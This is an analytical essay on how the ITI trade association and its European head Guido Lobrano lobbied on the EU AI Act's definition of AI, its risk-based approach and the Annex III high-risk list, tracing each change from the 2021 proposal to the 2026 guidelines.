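# Guido Lobrano and ITI on the EU AI Act's definition of AI, risk-based approach and high-risk list

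## Who Lobrano and ITI are, and what the Commission proposed in April 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies across industries and is stricter on uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans a few uses, sets demanding conditions for others, and leaves most alone. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. National governments and the European Parliament then spent about three years rewriting it, and it entered into force in August 2024.

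The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose European office Guido Lobrano heads, was one of the trade associations that lobbied on the text throughout. ITI did not oppose the Act as such. It supported the risk-based approach, the principle that duties should grow with the risk of a use, but argued about which software should count as AI, which uses should be high-risk, which company in a supply chain should carry the duties, and what should happen when an older law already governs the same product.

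### ITI and its Brussels office

ITI represents technology companies to governments in the United States and abroad. Its policy chief, Rob Strayer, told a US Senate subcommittee that its members include makers of hardware, software, semiconductors and network equipment, as well as cybersecurity, digital-services and internet companies (*Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, 2023). MacRumors (2017) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook among them. Strayer added that members both develop and deploy AI. A rule that moves a duty from the developer of a system to its user could therefore relieve some ITI members and burden others, or do both to the same company.

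Lobrano is ITI's senior vice president and director general for Europe. He is a lawyer by background, according to the European Internet Forum, and used to run digital and internal-market policy at BusinessEurope, the confederation of European industry. According to The Org's *Guido Lobrano*, he moved to ITI in October 2017 and opened its first European office, in Brussels. His portfolio includes AI, privacy, cybersecurity and competition policy.

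### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission had set out ideas for a law and invited comment on them in a White Paper in February 2020. The proposal that followed had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. A company would first have to check whether its software was an "AI system", which in the 2021 text depended partly on a list of programming techniques. If it was, nearly all the rules that applied depended on which of four risk tiers the use fell into.

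The Commission wanted to ban the practices in the top tier. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes proposal for regulating AI* gave two examples: social scoring by governments, and systems that manipulate people to get around their free will.

High-risk systems were the tier below the banned uses, and a company could sell them only after meeting a long set of requirements. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check under product safety law. It was also high-risk if it fell under Annex III, a list of areas and uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

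The third tier imposed only duties to inform. Users had to be told that a chatbot was a machine, and whoever published a deepfake had to label it. These duties could apply alongside the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that screened job applicants would have belonged to both tiers.

All other systems, including spam filters and video games, stayed free of new obligations, though the Library of Congress noted in *European Union* (2021) that providers of low-risk systems could follow the high-risk rules voluntarily. This tier was meant to be by far the largest. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament who steered the Act, estimated that 80 to 90% of AI activities would escape regulation, as Jedidiah Bracy reported for the privacy association IAPP. That is a negotiator's estimate, and it depends on the definition of AI. A definition that covers more ordinary software makes the unregulated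 share look larger, even if the number of regulated systems also rises.

Most of the cost sat in the high-risk tier. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The proposal made that company the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before the first sale the provider had to work through roughly these steps:

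1. Set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and keep it running over the system's whole life.
2. Check that the training data were relevant, representative and free of errors.
3. Write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging.
4. Give buyers enough information to interpret the system's output.
5. Design the system so that a person could oversee it and stop it.
6. Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
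7. Assess the system against all of the above, sign a declaration that it complied, attach the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, and enter the system in a public EU database.

EDRi (2022), a network of digital-rights organisations, pointed out that for most Annex III uses the provider would assess its own compliance, with no outside inspector. EDRi also thought the proposal placed too few duties on the employer who buys the software, called the "user" in the 2021 text and the "deployer" in the final Act. A user had to follow the provider's instructions, enter relevant data and monitor the system, but did not have to assess how the system might affect applicants' fundamental rights.

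Self-assessment is cheaper than inspection, but it leaves the provider with the risk of having judged wrongly. The law firm VdA links the size of the Act's fines to this reliance on self-regulation. Article 71 of the 2021 proposal set the maximum fine at €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Another trade association, CCIA (2021), highlighted the 6% figure in its reaction on the day the proposal was published. The 6% limit applied only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million faced a maximum fine of €30 million, or 15% of its turnover.

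The 6% ceiling covered only banned practices and failures in data quality. Fines for other breaches of the high-risk rules were capped at €20 million or 4%. The final Act raised the top fine to €35 million or 7% but limited it to banned practices, and lowered the ceiling for most other breaches to €15 million or 3%. A provider of hiring software therefore faced a lower maximum fine under the 2024 Act than under the 2021 proposal.

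### From proposal to law

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the Parliament and the Council have to pass them. Voters elect the Parliament's members directly, and the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each body first settles its own version, and then both must agree on the same text. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the agreed text applies directly in every member state, and national parliaments do not have to turn it into national law.

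In the Council of the EU, government officials worked through the proposal clause by clause. A Council working paper from November 2021 has one column for the Commission's wording and two for a government's redrafts and comments. Ministers adopted their negotiating position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022.

Parliament took longer. Its internal-market and civil-liberties committees approved a text on 11 May 2023, and the full chamber approved it on 14 June with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to The Progressive Post's *Tightening the guardrails for AI*. The law directory Chambers called the result a significant departure from both earlier versions. Right after the vote, Tudorache asked to open talks with the Council, saying, "In fact, we start tonight" (European Parliament, 2023).

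Those talks are the trilogue, in which negotiators for Parliament and the Council, with the Commission taking part, revise the text until they agree on a single version. They reached a deal in December 2023. Verfassungsblog (2024) described fears that the German, French and Italian governments might still block it, which ended when the member states' ambassadors approved the compromise on 2 February 2024. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024, the Council held its own on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

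The Act scheduled its high-risk duties to apply in 2026 and 2027, after its entry into force. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and that amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. Draft Commission guidelines give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of product safety law. In December 2026, more than five years after the April 2021 proposal, the seller of hiring software still has no legal duty under the Act to carry out its version of the seven steps.

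### What ITI published, and when

Lobby groups could try to influence the Act at several stages: the 2020 consultation on the White Paper, a feedback round on the proposal that closed on 6 August 2021, the drafting of the Council's and Parliament's positions, and the trilogue. ITI's documents date from several of these stages. They are different kinds of documents, so some are stronger evidence than others of what ITI itself wanted.

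- June 2020, ITI paper. In its answer to the White Paper, ITI wanted the definition of high risk to take account of a system's complexity and of how probable and irreversible the worst-case harm would be. Stolton (2020), in *Stakeholders weigh in on EU's future AI plans*, quoted the passage.
- March 2021, ITI paper. ITI issued its Global AI Policy Recommendations a month before the proposal. In the summary by NIGP (2023), an American association for public procurement, ITI encouraged governments to regulate specific harms and to take a risk-based approach.
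- September 2022, ITI paper. ITI (2022) set out principles for transparency rules. In the notes ITI defined an AI system and a high-risk application, and criticised two articles of the Commission's proposal.
- Undated, but from before the committee vote of May 2023, joint statement. ITI and thirteen other organisations addressed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* to Parliament while its negotiators were still drafting.
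- 29 September 2023, joint statement. ITI was one of fifteen signatories of the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), which went to both Council and Parliament during the trilogue.
- 27 November 2023, joint statement. ITI and five other associations wrote about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many purposes and go into many other products. The text, published by BSA (2023), a software industry association, includes an objection to late additions on copyright.
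- April 2026, joint statement. ITI signed a letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI, again published by BSA, alongside more than a dozen other associations.

All seven of these are statements by ITI or a coalition rather than by Lobrano, although AI policy is part of his job. He did speak in his own name in an ITI release on a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. He said that ITI shared the law's goal and wanted "improved accuracy and balance of the rules". In its comments, ITI then asked the Commission to replace or supplement some size thresholds with better measures of a company's actual effect on the market. In its AI Act documents, ITI similarly supports the law's aim but disputes its criteria.

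ITI's own papers establish its view on three of the disputed points: how to define AI, what makes a use high-risk, and which duties should fall on the company that puts a system to use. Its requests to keep Annex III short, avoid duplicating other EU laws and clarify the Act's reach outside the EU appear only in joint statements, as does its verdict on the proposal as a whole. The signatories of the fourteen-body statement included carmakers, insurers and makers of garden machinery, as well as Lobrano's former employer BusinessEurope. Because the text suited all of them, it shows what ITI was willing to sign but is weak evidence of which items ITI cared about most.

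The fourteen organisations jointly backed the "original intent" of the Commission's 2021 text and worried that Parliament would stray from it. By September 2023 the fifteen signatories were complaining of vague concepts, overlapping rules and longer lists of high-risk and banned uses, though they said they had supported a risk-based approach since the proposal. ITI had already supported that approach in its papers of 2020 and 2021.

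But nearly everyone in the debate could accept a risk-based approach while disagreeing about which uses belonged in the upper tiers. Stolton reported that the consumer organisation BEUC, responding in 2020 to the same White Paper as ITI, wanted the approach broadened and combined with a precautionary one.

ITI's only detailed criticism of the Commission's text in its own name is narrower. ITI argued that the text did not sufficiently separate two kinds of transparency, though it added that pending amendments might solve the problem. Article 13 of the proposal dealt with whether the user of a high-risk system could interpret its output, and Article 52 with whether people knew they were talking to a machine. The objection to using "transparency" for both seems fair but fairly minor, because the two articles had different audiences. For a hiring chatbot, Article 13 concerned the employer and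 Article 52 the applicant. ITI also described both articles as applying to "deployers", whereas the proposal placed both duties on providers. The paper's definition of a deployer overlaps with what the Act calls a provider, so ITI's requests about who should do what need some restating in the Act's terms before they can be compared with the law.

ITI took a tougher line in Washington. On 12 September 2023, seventeen days before the joint call in Brussels, Strayer told the Senate subcommittee that new AI legislation made sense only where existing law failed to deal with a specific harm. The Brussels signatories set no such condition and asked for a narrower version of a broad new law. The two positions are compatible if ITI saw the risk-based approach as the least burdensome form of a law the EU was going to pass anyway. ITI did not say this, and it is an inference from the timing and the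 audiences.

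## What should count as AI

ITI's request on the definition is one bullet point in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, dated 23 February 2023 in Insurance Europe's copy. The statement urged Parliament to choose a definition "recognised by industry" and "in line with OECD work" that "does not include non-AI tools". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, had adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019. The statement's wording is the coalition's. ITI's own 2022 transparency paper includes a definition in its notes, but this is weak evidence of what ITI wanted in the law.

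The signatories gave no reasons. The argument that other associations and officials made for a request like theirs goes roughly as follows:

1. The definition fixes how much software the Act can reach.
2. The 2021 techniques list, Annex I of the Commission's proposal, took in ordinary statistics and search methods.
3. If countries share a definition, companies that sell in several of them spend less on compliance and trade more easily.

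### Six wordings

The Commission's 2021 text defined an AI system as software that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The software also had to be developed with at least one technique from a list of three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third that the Council of Europe quotes as "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

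The Commission's Salvatore Scalzo writes in his slides that the definition was meant to cover all AI, including older symbolic programs, which use facts and rules instead of learning from data. The Act would then regulate "concrete high-risk use cases" rather than the technology itself.

Without the list of techniques, the Commission's definition is close to the OECD's 2019 definition, which Aspen Digital reproduces and which names no techniques. Read literally, the 2021 list made the Commission's definition narrower than the OECD's, because software also had to use a listed technique. So in February 2023 it was not obvious that the coalition could both adopt the OECD's wording and keep out "non-AI tools". The two aims were compatible only if regulators applied a common-sense idea of AI when reading the OECD's definition.

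| Text | Kind of thing | Autonomy | Objectives | Method | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Machine-based system | Varying levels | Human-defined | No test | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Commission, 2021 | Software | Not in the definition | Human-defined | A technique from the list | The same, plus content |
| Council, 2022 | System | "Elements of autonomy" | A given set | Infers, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | The same, plus content |
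| Parliament, 2023 | Machine-based system | Varying levels | Explicit or implicit | No test | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Machine-based system | Varies, as does adaptiveness | Explicit or implicit | Infers from input how to generate outputs | The same, plus content |
| Final Act, 2024 | Machine-based system | Varying levels; may adapt after deployment | Explicit or implicit | Infers from input how to generate outputs | The same, plus content |

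National governments deleted the list in the general approach, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), to separate AI from "more classical software systems". They also removed the Commission's power to amend the list, though the Commission could still specify techniques in later implementing acts. But much of the list's content survived in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Recital 6a counts logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods as machine learning, which brought back the statistics that industry had objected to. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called the new definition "slightly narrower", which seems about right.

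The European Parliament, by contrast, left any test of method out of its definition. In its recitals, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents alongside the Council's, the Parliament aimed to distinguish AI from simpler software but also warned that "comparably simpler techniques" such as decision trees may leave legal gaps for the Act to fill.

The OECD then changed its own definition. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* gives the version of 8 November 2023, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The final Article 3(1) uses nearly the same words. The Council's text had used "infers" eleven months earlier, and Parliament's had already included "explicit or implicit objectives". It is unclear from the dates who borrowed from whom, but the EU did not simply adopt a finished international standard.

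The OECD's wording is not plainly narrower than the Commission's. "Machine-based system" is wider than "software", and the OECD's wording covers implicit objectives as well as human-defined ones. Only "infers" clearly narrows the text, and the OECD had not yet adopted it when ITI signed the joint statement. Observers at the time disagreed about Parliament's wording. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, relaying Euractiv's reporting of March 2023, described it as the narrower option, while Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* described it as broader than the Commission's. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed Parliament's wording, and its director general called the scope "a lot more precise, despite it being made wider" in *A text we can work with* (2023).

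### Three programs under each wording

Suppose a sales manager fits a straight line to two years of monthly sales in a spreadsheet and uses it to forecast sales. A benefits office runs a program that calculates payments from income and number of children, using officials' rules that someone typed in. A software company sells a model that learned from past hiring decisions to rank job applicants. The entries below are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree.

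| Text | Spreadsheet regression | Hand-written benefit rules | Trained applicant ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | In, read literally | In, read literally | In |
| Commission, 2021 | In, as a statistical approach | In if it works as an expert system | In |
| Council, 2022 | Probably in | Out, unless software reasons over the rules | In |
| Parliament, 2023 | Unclear; turns on autonomy | Unclear; turns on autonomy | In |
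| OECD, 2023 | Unclear; turns on "infers" | Unclear; turns on "infers" | In |
| Final Act, 2024 | Probably out, under the 2025 guidelines | Out, unless software reasons over the rules | In |

The ranker falls under every version, so for a seller of ordinary machine-learning hiring software the choice of wording made no difference.

Software that applies the benefit rules is hard to classify. The Council's recital 6 excludes a system that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the final Act has the same exclusion. But recital 6b includes expert systems, whose rules are also usually written by people. The difference is that an expert system has an inference engine, a component that chains rules together to draw conclusions nobody typed in. A benefits office could therefore move its software into or out of the Act's scope by rebuilding the program, even if the outcome of every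 claim stayed the same.

### Does the definition matter if only high-risk uses carry heavy duties?

In *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, the law firm CMS considers "AI system" probably the most important term in the Act because it determines what the Act covers. Software outside the definition is subject to neither the bans nor the high-risk duties.

Falling within the definition is much less of a burden than the premise suggests, though. The sales forecast would carry no high-risk duties under any of the EU texts, because forecasting sales is not a use on Annex III. This weakens the complaint about harmless software. In ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech-Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), the analyst Patrick Grady objected that the scope took in "AI systems we've been using over the past 30 years". That fairly describes the 2021 techniques list, but most such systems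 would have needed only a check that their use was not high-risk. For a company with hundreds of small tools, those checks would be noticeable work, but far less than the seven steps that a high-risk provider has to complete.

The definition matters most when a simple method is used for a high-risk purpose. Annex III lists credit scoring, and many lenders use a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. Lenders often derive the points by logistic regression. A scorecard's provider has to meet the high-risk requirements only if the scorecard counts as AI. Gerard de Graaf (2024), the EU's digital envoy to the United States, listed credit scorecards as an example of AI systems in slides for a California legislative committee. He put Excel's auto-sum function outside the definition.

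The case for a broad definition is strongest for these systems. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, argued in a *Wired* essay of March 2022 that it was a mistake to restrict AI to "complex" machine learning. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* reports that she thought this could leave systems without oversight. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch similarly objected that the Council's narrower definition would exclude systems that already had "stark consequences" for people's rights and prospects. Left-of-centre members of Parliament also pushed for a broader text, according to Biometric Update.

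The reasoning is that harm comes from how a system is used, not from how it was built. If a benefits program wrongly refuses a family's claim, the family is just as badly off whether a person wrote the faulty rule or a model learned it. A faulty handwritten rule can also affect thousands of claims at once, as a badly trained model can.

One reply is that hand-written rules are easier to inspect, and that the Act is meant for systems people cannot understand. This is a reasonable argument for lighter duties, but a weaker one for no duties under the Act, since applicants rarely get to read the rules. Data protection and administrative law may still apply to the excluded program, so how much protection is lost depends on how well those laws work.

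According to the Hertie School, Bryson also saw a danger in an overly broad definition and worried about rules that "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system". I think this incentive arises wherever the definition's boundary lies.

 

A narrow definition of AI gives a lender a reason to replace a trained model with a points formula, even a less accurate one, if doing so removes the high-risk duties. That conflicts with Grady's own principle of technology neutrality, which is that there should be a level playing field between processes that use AI and processes that do not.

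The premise about trade is harder to test because its supporters predicted the direction of the effect but gave no figures. De Graaf's slides list international convergence as one aim of the EU's definition, and Parliament's recital 6 mentions harmonisation and "wide acceptance". A shared definition lets a company determine once whether its product is AI, but it does not help with deciding whether the use is high-risk or with the documentation and testing that follow, and these steps account for most of the cost. Governments can also give the same words different meanings when each issues its own guidance.

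### The 2025 guidelines

The European Commission issued such guidance in February 2025, in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines do not bind the courts. They interpret each element of the definition and read some of them broadly. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and even biological systems that provide computational capacity. A system need not adapt after deployment to qualify, because under the Act's definition it only "may" adapt.

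The guidelines accept two families of inference techniques, which Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises as machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. One example is an email spam filter that has learned from labelled messages. Two of the three groups on the 2021 techniques list therefore remain as guidance.

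More of the third group, statistics and search, falls outside the definition. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, and simple predictors whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. They also exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and they name linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. The Commission concedes that some of these systems can infer, but considers their capacity to analyse patterns too limited.

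This comes close to what the coalition meant by leaving out "non-AI tools". It also creates a problem, because Article 3(1) requires that an AI system infer but sets no threshold for how well it must do so. De Graaf's slides in 2024 classed a credit scorecard built by logistic regression as an AI system. A year later, its provider could cite the guidelines to argue that it was not one.

Linklaters' *EU* calls the definition "opaque" and finds that the guidelines "muddy the waters further", but doubts how much this matters when the heavy duties apply so narrowly. It matters a good deal for scorecards and similar tools. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, usefully proposes that a definition should be clear, broad enough for future technology, and changeable only through the legislative process. The final text is broad enough but not very clear. The Commission can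 no longer amend a list of techniques, but its guidelines now have some of the same effect.

### How much of this was ITI's doing

Other groups had made the same complaint eighteen months before ITI signed the joint statement. On 6 August 2021 a group of national AI associations, including Germany's KI Bundesverband, called the definition "too broad" in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Four days later DIGITALEUROPE (2021) called it "too wide" and singled out the logic-based and statistical approaches on the list.

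BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* made the same complaint but proposed a different definition, the one by the EU's own High-Level Expert Group on AI. BusinessEurope later signed the joint statement, which used the OECD wording, so industry had agreed that the Act's definition was flawed before it agreed on what should replace it.

The Council had also dropped the 2021 proposal's list of AI techniques two months before the joint statement. Parliament's negotiators settled on OECD-style wording within weeks of the statement, so it could have had some influence. But conservative groups in Parliament already favoured a narrower definition, and thirteen other associations had also signed the statement.

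## Which uses should be high-risk

The heavy duties apply only to high-risk uses, so which uses count as high-risk probably mattered more to ITI's members than the definition of AI did. ITI's support for a risk-based approach consists of three claims. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others, and none of it is in Lobrano's own words.

One industry claim is that the law should regulate uses, not technologies. ITI came close to saying this on its own in March 2021, when it encouraged governments to regulate specific harms. In November 2023 it also signed a six-association text on general-purpose AI. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, carries that text in its *AI Act* under a headline about "Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control", though the headline may be DOT Europe's own. Industry mostly got what it wanted on this from the start. According to *European Parliament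 Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the Act generally classifies uses, not models or tools. The same language model can be high-risk in a hiring product but not in a video game.

ITI also held that strict duties should be reserved for the most serious risks. The best evidence is its 2020 response to the White Paper, where it used the criteria of complexity, probability and irreversibility.

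The request for a short Annex III came from the coalition, whose *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of February 2023 urged Parliament to include "only use-cases that are truly high-risk". The statement did not name any uses to remove or explain how to decide which uses are "truly" high-risk. It also did not mention the Commission's power to extend the list, so it at most implied that Annex III should be hard to extend.

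These claims are in tension. Listing uses is a simple way to regulate them, but it treats every tool within a listed use alike, including the harmless ones. Lawmakers mostly addressed this by exempting harmless tools rather than by removing uses from the list.

### The joint statement and BEUC's objection

The signatories of the February 2023 statement worried that Parliament was straying from the Commission's text, but they also applauded "many important modifications" that Parliament had already suggested. They had good reason to want changes on high-risk uses, because the Commission's 2021 text had no exemption for a harmless tool in a listed use. The Council had added one eleven weeks before the statement.

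BEUC, the consumer organisation, objected that the proposal already covered too few uses. Neither the 2021 list nor the final one includes an online shop's use of AI to set each customer's price, or a motor insurer's use of it to set each customer's premium. Both affect far more consumers than some listed uses, such as software that helps a judge research the law.

ITI's 2020 criteria would rank an overcharge of a few euros as low risk because it is easy to refund, though counting the people affected would raise the ranking. The high-risk duties may still be the wrong remedy, and consumer and data protection law already apply. But BEUC's objection exposes a weakness in the coalition's request, because nobody can tell which uses are "truly high-risk" without deciding how to add up small harms to many people.

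### The two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, start from a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Writing "not for hiring" into the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertisements show the product ranking applicants. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole tool may count as high-risk.

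The product route still covers AI in products that need an outside safety check. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission interprets "safety component" broadly. AI can qualify even if its maker never meant it to perform a safety function, provided that its failure could endanger people or property. Examples include lift doors and lane assistance. Features that only save energy or improve service do not qualify if their errors pose no danger.

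The other route runs through Annex III, which in the final Act has eight areas:

1. Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising emotions.
2. Critical infrastructure, including road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks.
3. Education, including admissions, grading and the detection of cheating.
4. Employment, both recruitment and the management of people at work.
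5. Essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.
6. Law enforcement, such as assessing evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.
7. Migration, asylum and border control.
8. Courts and democratic processes, including systems meant to influence elections.

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it also serves one of the specific uses that Annex III lists under that area. Software that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements relates to employment, but the European Commission places it outside the list because it does not recruit or select anyone. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is not doing law enforcement, since it acts on its own behalf to meet its legal obligations.

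### What the Council and Parliament changed

Under the 2021 proposal, every AI system with a listed use was high-risk. In the general approach, ministers removed three uses by police and border authorities: detecting deepfakes, analysing crime data and checking travel documents. They added critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. They also exempted any listed system whose output would be "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to cause a significant risk.

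Parliament lengthened the list of high-risk uses but also raised the threshold for treating a listed use as high-risk. Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the expansion of the list, which included systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. Under Parliament's text, however, a listed use was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, and CCIA's *AI Act* (2023) counted this higher threshold among the "useful improvements". Parliament's version was therefore stricter than the Commission's proposal for a large social media company but more lenient for a provider of harmless hiring software.

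Negotiators kept the election systems in the final Act and dropped the recommender systems. They also rewrote the condition as the Article 6(3) exemption. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates in its draft guidelines and the Act's recitals:

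- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

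A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it involves no judgement or prediction.

In a letter during the trilogue, DOT Europe (2023) objected that classing all profiling as high-risk would undermine the flexibility to match rules to risk. The letter does not establish ITI's view. The objection is right in principle, because some profiling is harmless, but a firm rule is harder for providers to argue their way around. Most of the Annex III uses that worry people, such as scoring borrowers or predicting reoffending, consist of evaluating individuals, so an exemption open to profiling could have removed much of the list from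 the high-risk category.

### Two hiring tools under four texts

Suppose one company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, another sells a tool that only converts CVs to a common format, and both tools count as AI. The entries for the converter are interpretations, since no court has ruled on it.

| Text | Rule for a listed use | Applicant ranker | CV converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Always high-risk | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
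| Council, 2022 | High-risk unless the output is purely accessory | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| Parliament, 2023 | High-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm | High-risk | Probably exempt, after notifying an authority |
| Final Act, 2024 | High-risk unless it meets an Article 6(3) condition and does no profiling | High-risk | Probably exempt |

The ranker was a clear case from the start. Eight days after the proposal came out, the Commission official Gabriele Mazzini used recruitment as one of two examples of high risk in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). ITI's criteria support the classification reasonably well. One lost application does limited damage, but if many employers buy the same tool, a systematic error can shut the same person out of job after job, and the lost years are hard to make up for.

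Under the European Commission's draft, the ranker's provider cannot avoid the high-risk duties by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. A tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list is high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because the list is a main input to their decision. Human oversight is itself one of the duties on a high-risk system, so a provider cannot use it to avoid them. Profiling also keeps the ranker high-risk, since it evaluates applicants' suitability from their personal data.

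The case for exempting the converter is much stronger. According to the draft, changing file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories may count as preparatory work, as long as the software doesn't evaluate what it finds. If the company adds a button that puts the "most relevant" CVs first, the converter probably loses the exemption. The Commission makes a similar distinction for software that writes job descriptions. It exempts a tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into text, but not one that chooses the qualifications itself, because they affect who gets the job.

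If a company splits a product into a converter and a ranker but sells them as one package, the Commission still treats the package as a single high-risk system. The rule is less clear when an employer buys the two from different companies. The draft allows the exemption only if a tool is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case. Read strictly, that could cover any converter whose output goes into someone else's ranker. The converter is probably not high-risk if its maker neither intended nor advertised that use, but it would help if the final guidelines clarified this.

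Even a harmless-looking converter can garble a foreign diploma, and the recruiter may then reject a qualified applicant without knowing why. The Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain" in exempt systems. It also treats the four conditions as exhaustive and does not separately assess how risky a system is, so the exemption depends mostly on a tool's role in a decision. Under ITI's 2020 criteria, the harm itself would have been considered. Under the draft, the provider of a ranking tool could not avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the tool has an excellent safety record.

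All this is provisional. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### The provider as judge of its own exemption

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it does, because the exemption saves it a great deal of work. On the day of Parliament's vote, the digital-rights group Access Now described the classification process in Article 6 as having a "loophole" in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) and called on negotiators to deal with it. The version it was criticising had a stronger check than the final one. Parliament's version would have required the provider to send a reasoned notification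 to a national authority, which would then have had three months to object. A provider that sold a wrongly classified system before the three months were up would have risked a fine.

Instead of that review, the final Act requires the provider to write down why the system is exempt and register it in the EU database before selling it. The provider must hand over the assessment if an authority asks. An authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop registration for exempt systems, but its May 2026 draft still has a section on registering and monitoring them.

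The exemption is not the only part of the Act that relies on self-assessment, since providers also assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses. But a high-risk provider has to keep technical documentation and logs that an investigator can examine later, while an exempt provider needs only its own assessment, from which it has the most to gain. Complaints will not reveal many mistakes either, because applicants whom the software wrongly ranked low will seldom know that it existed.

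Registration is a small burden, but it therefore matters, because without it an authority would hardly know which exemptions to check. The safeguards should deter a company from calling an obvious ranking system a "preparatory" tool. They look weaker for borderline products, where a provider can make a good-faith mistake that happens to benefit it, and an authority with few staff may never open the file. ADVANT Nctm expects the main challenge for many organisations to be documenting why a system is not high-risk. That documentation would be some progress, though a carefully written file can still reach the wrong conclusion.

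### Does the list rest on evidence?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers (2024) recommends basing the Act's high-risk categories on evidence. He finds "limited reliance on empirical evidence" in the Act, closed risk categories fixed in advance, and no proper weighing of risks against benefits. ITI's coalition and BEUC both argued about the length of Annex III as if the amount of risk were already known, which Ebers disputes.

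The criticism is persuasive, but it does not favour a shorter list. A list based on evidence of actual harm might drop some uses and add others, including consumer uses that BEUC cared about. In 2021, many of these systems were new, and the people they harmed often could not tell. If lawmakers had waited for good data, hiring and credit tools would have gone without high-risk rules for years. A provisional list with regular revisions is a reasonable answer, if the revisions use evidence.

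The final Act requires the Commission to review Annex III every year and lets it add uses by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Every addition is therefore judged against the original list, so if the evidence for that list was thin, the comparison is weak too. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall, a power the 2021 proposal did not give it. The Commission may also amend the Article 6(3) conditions.

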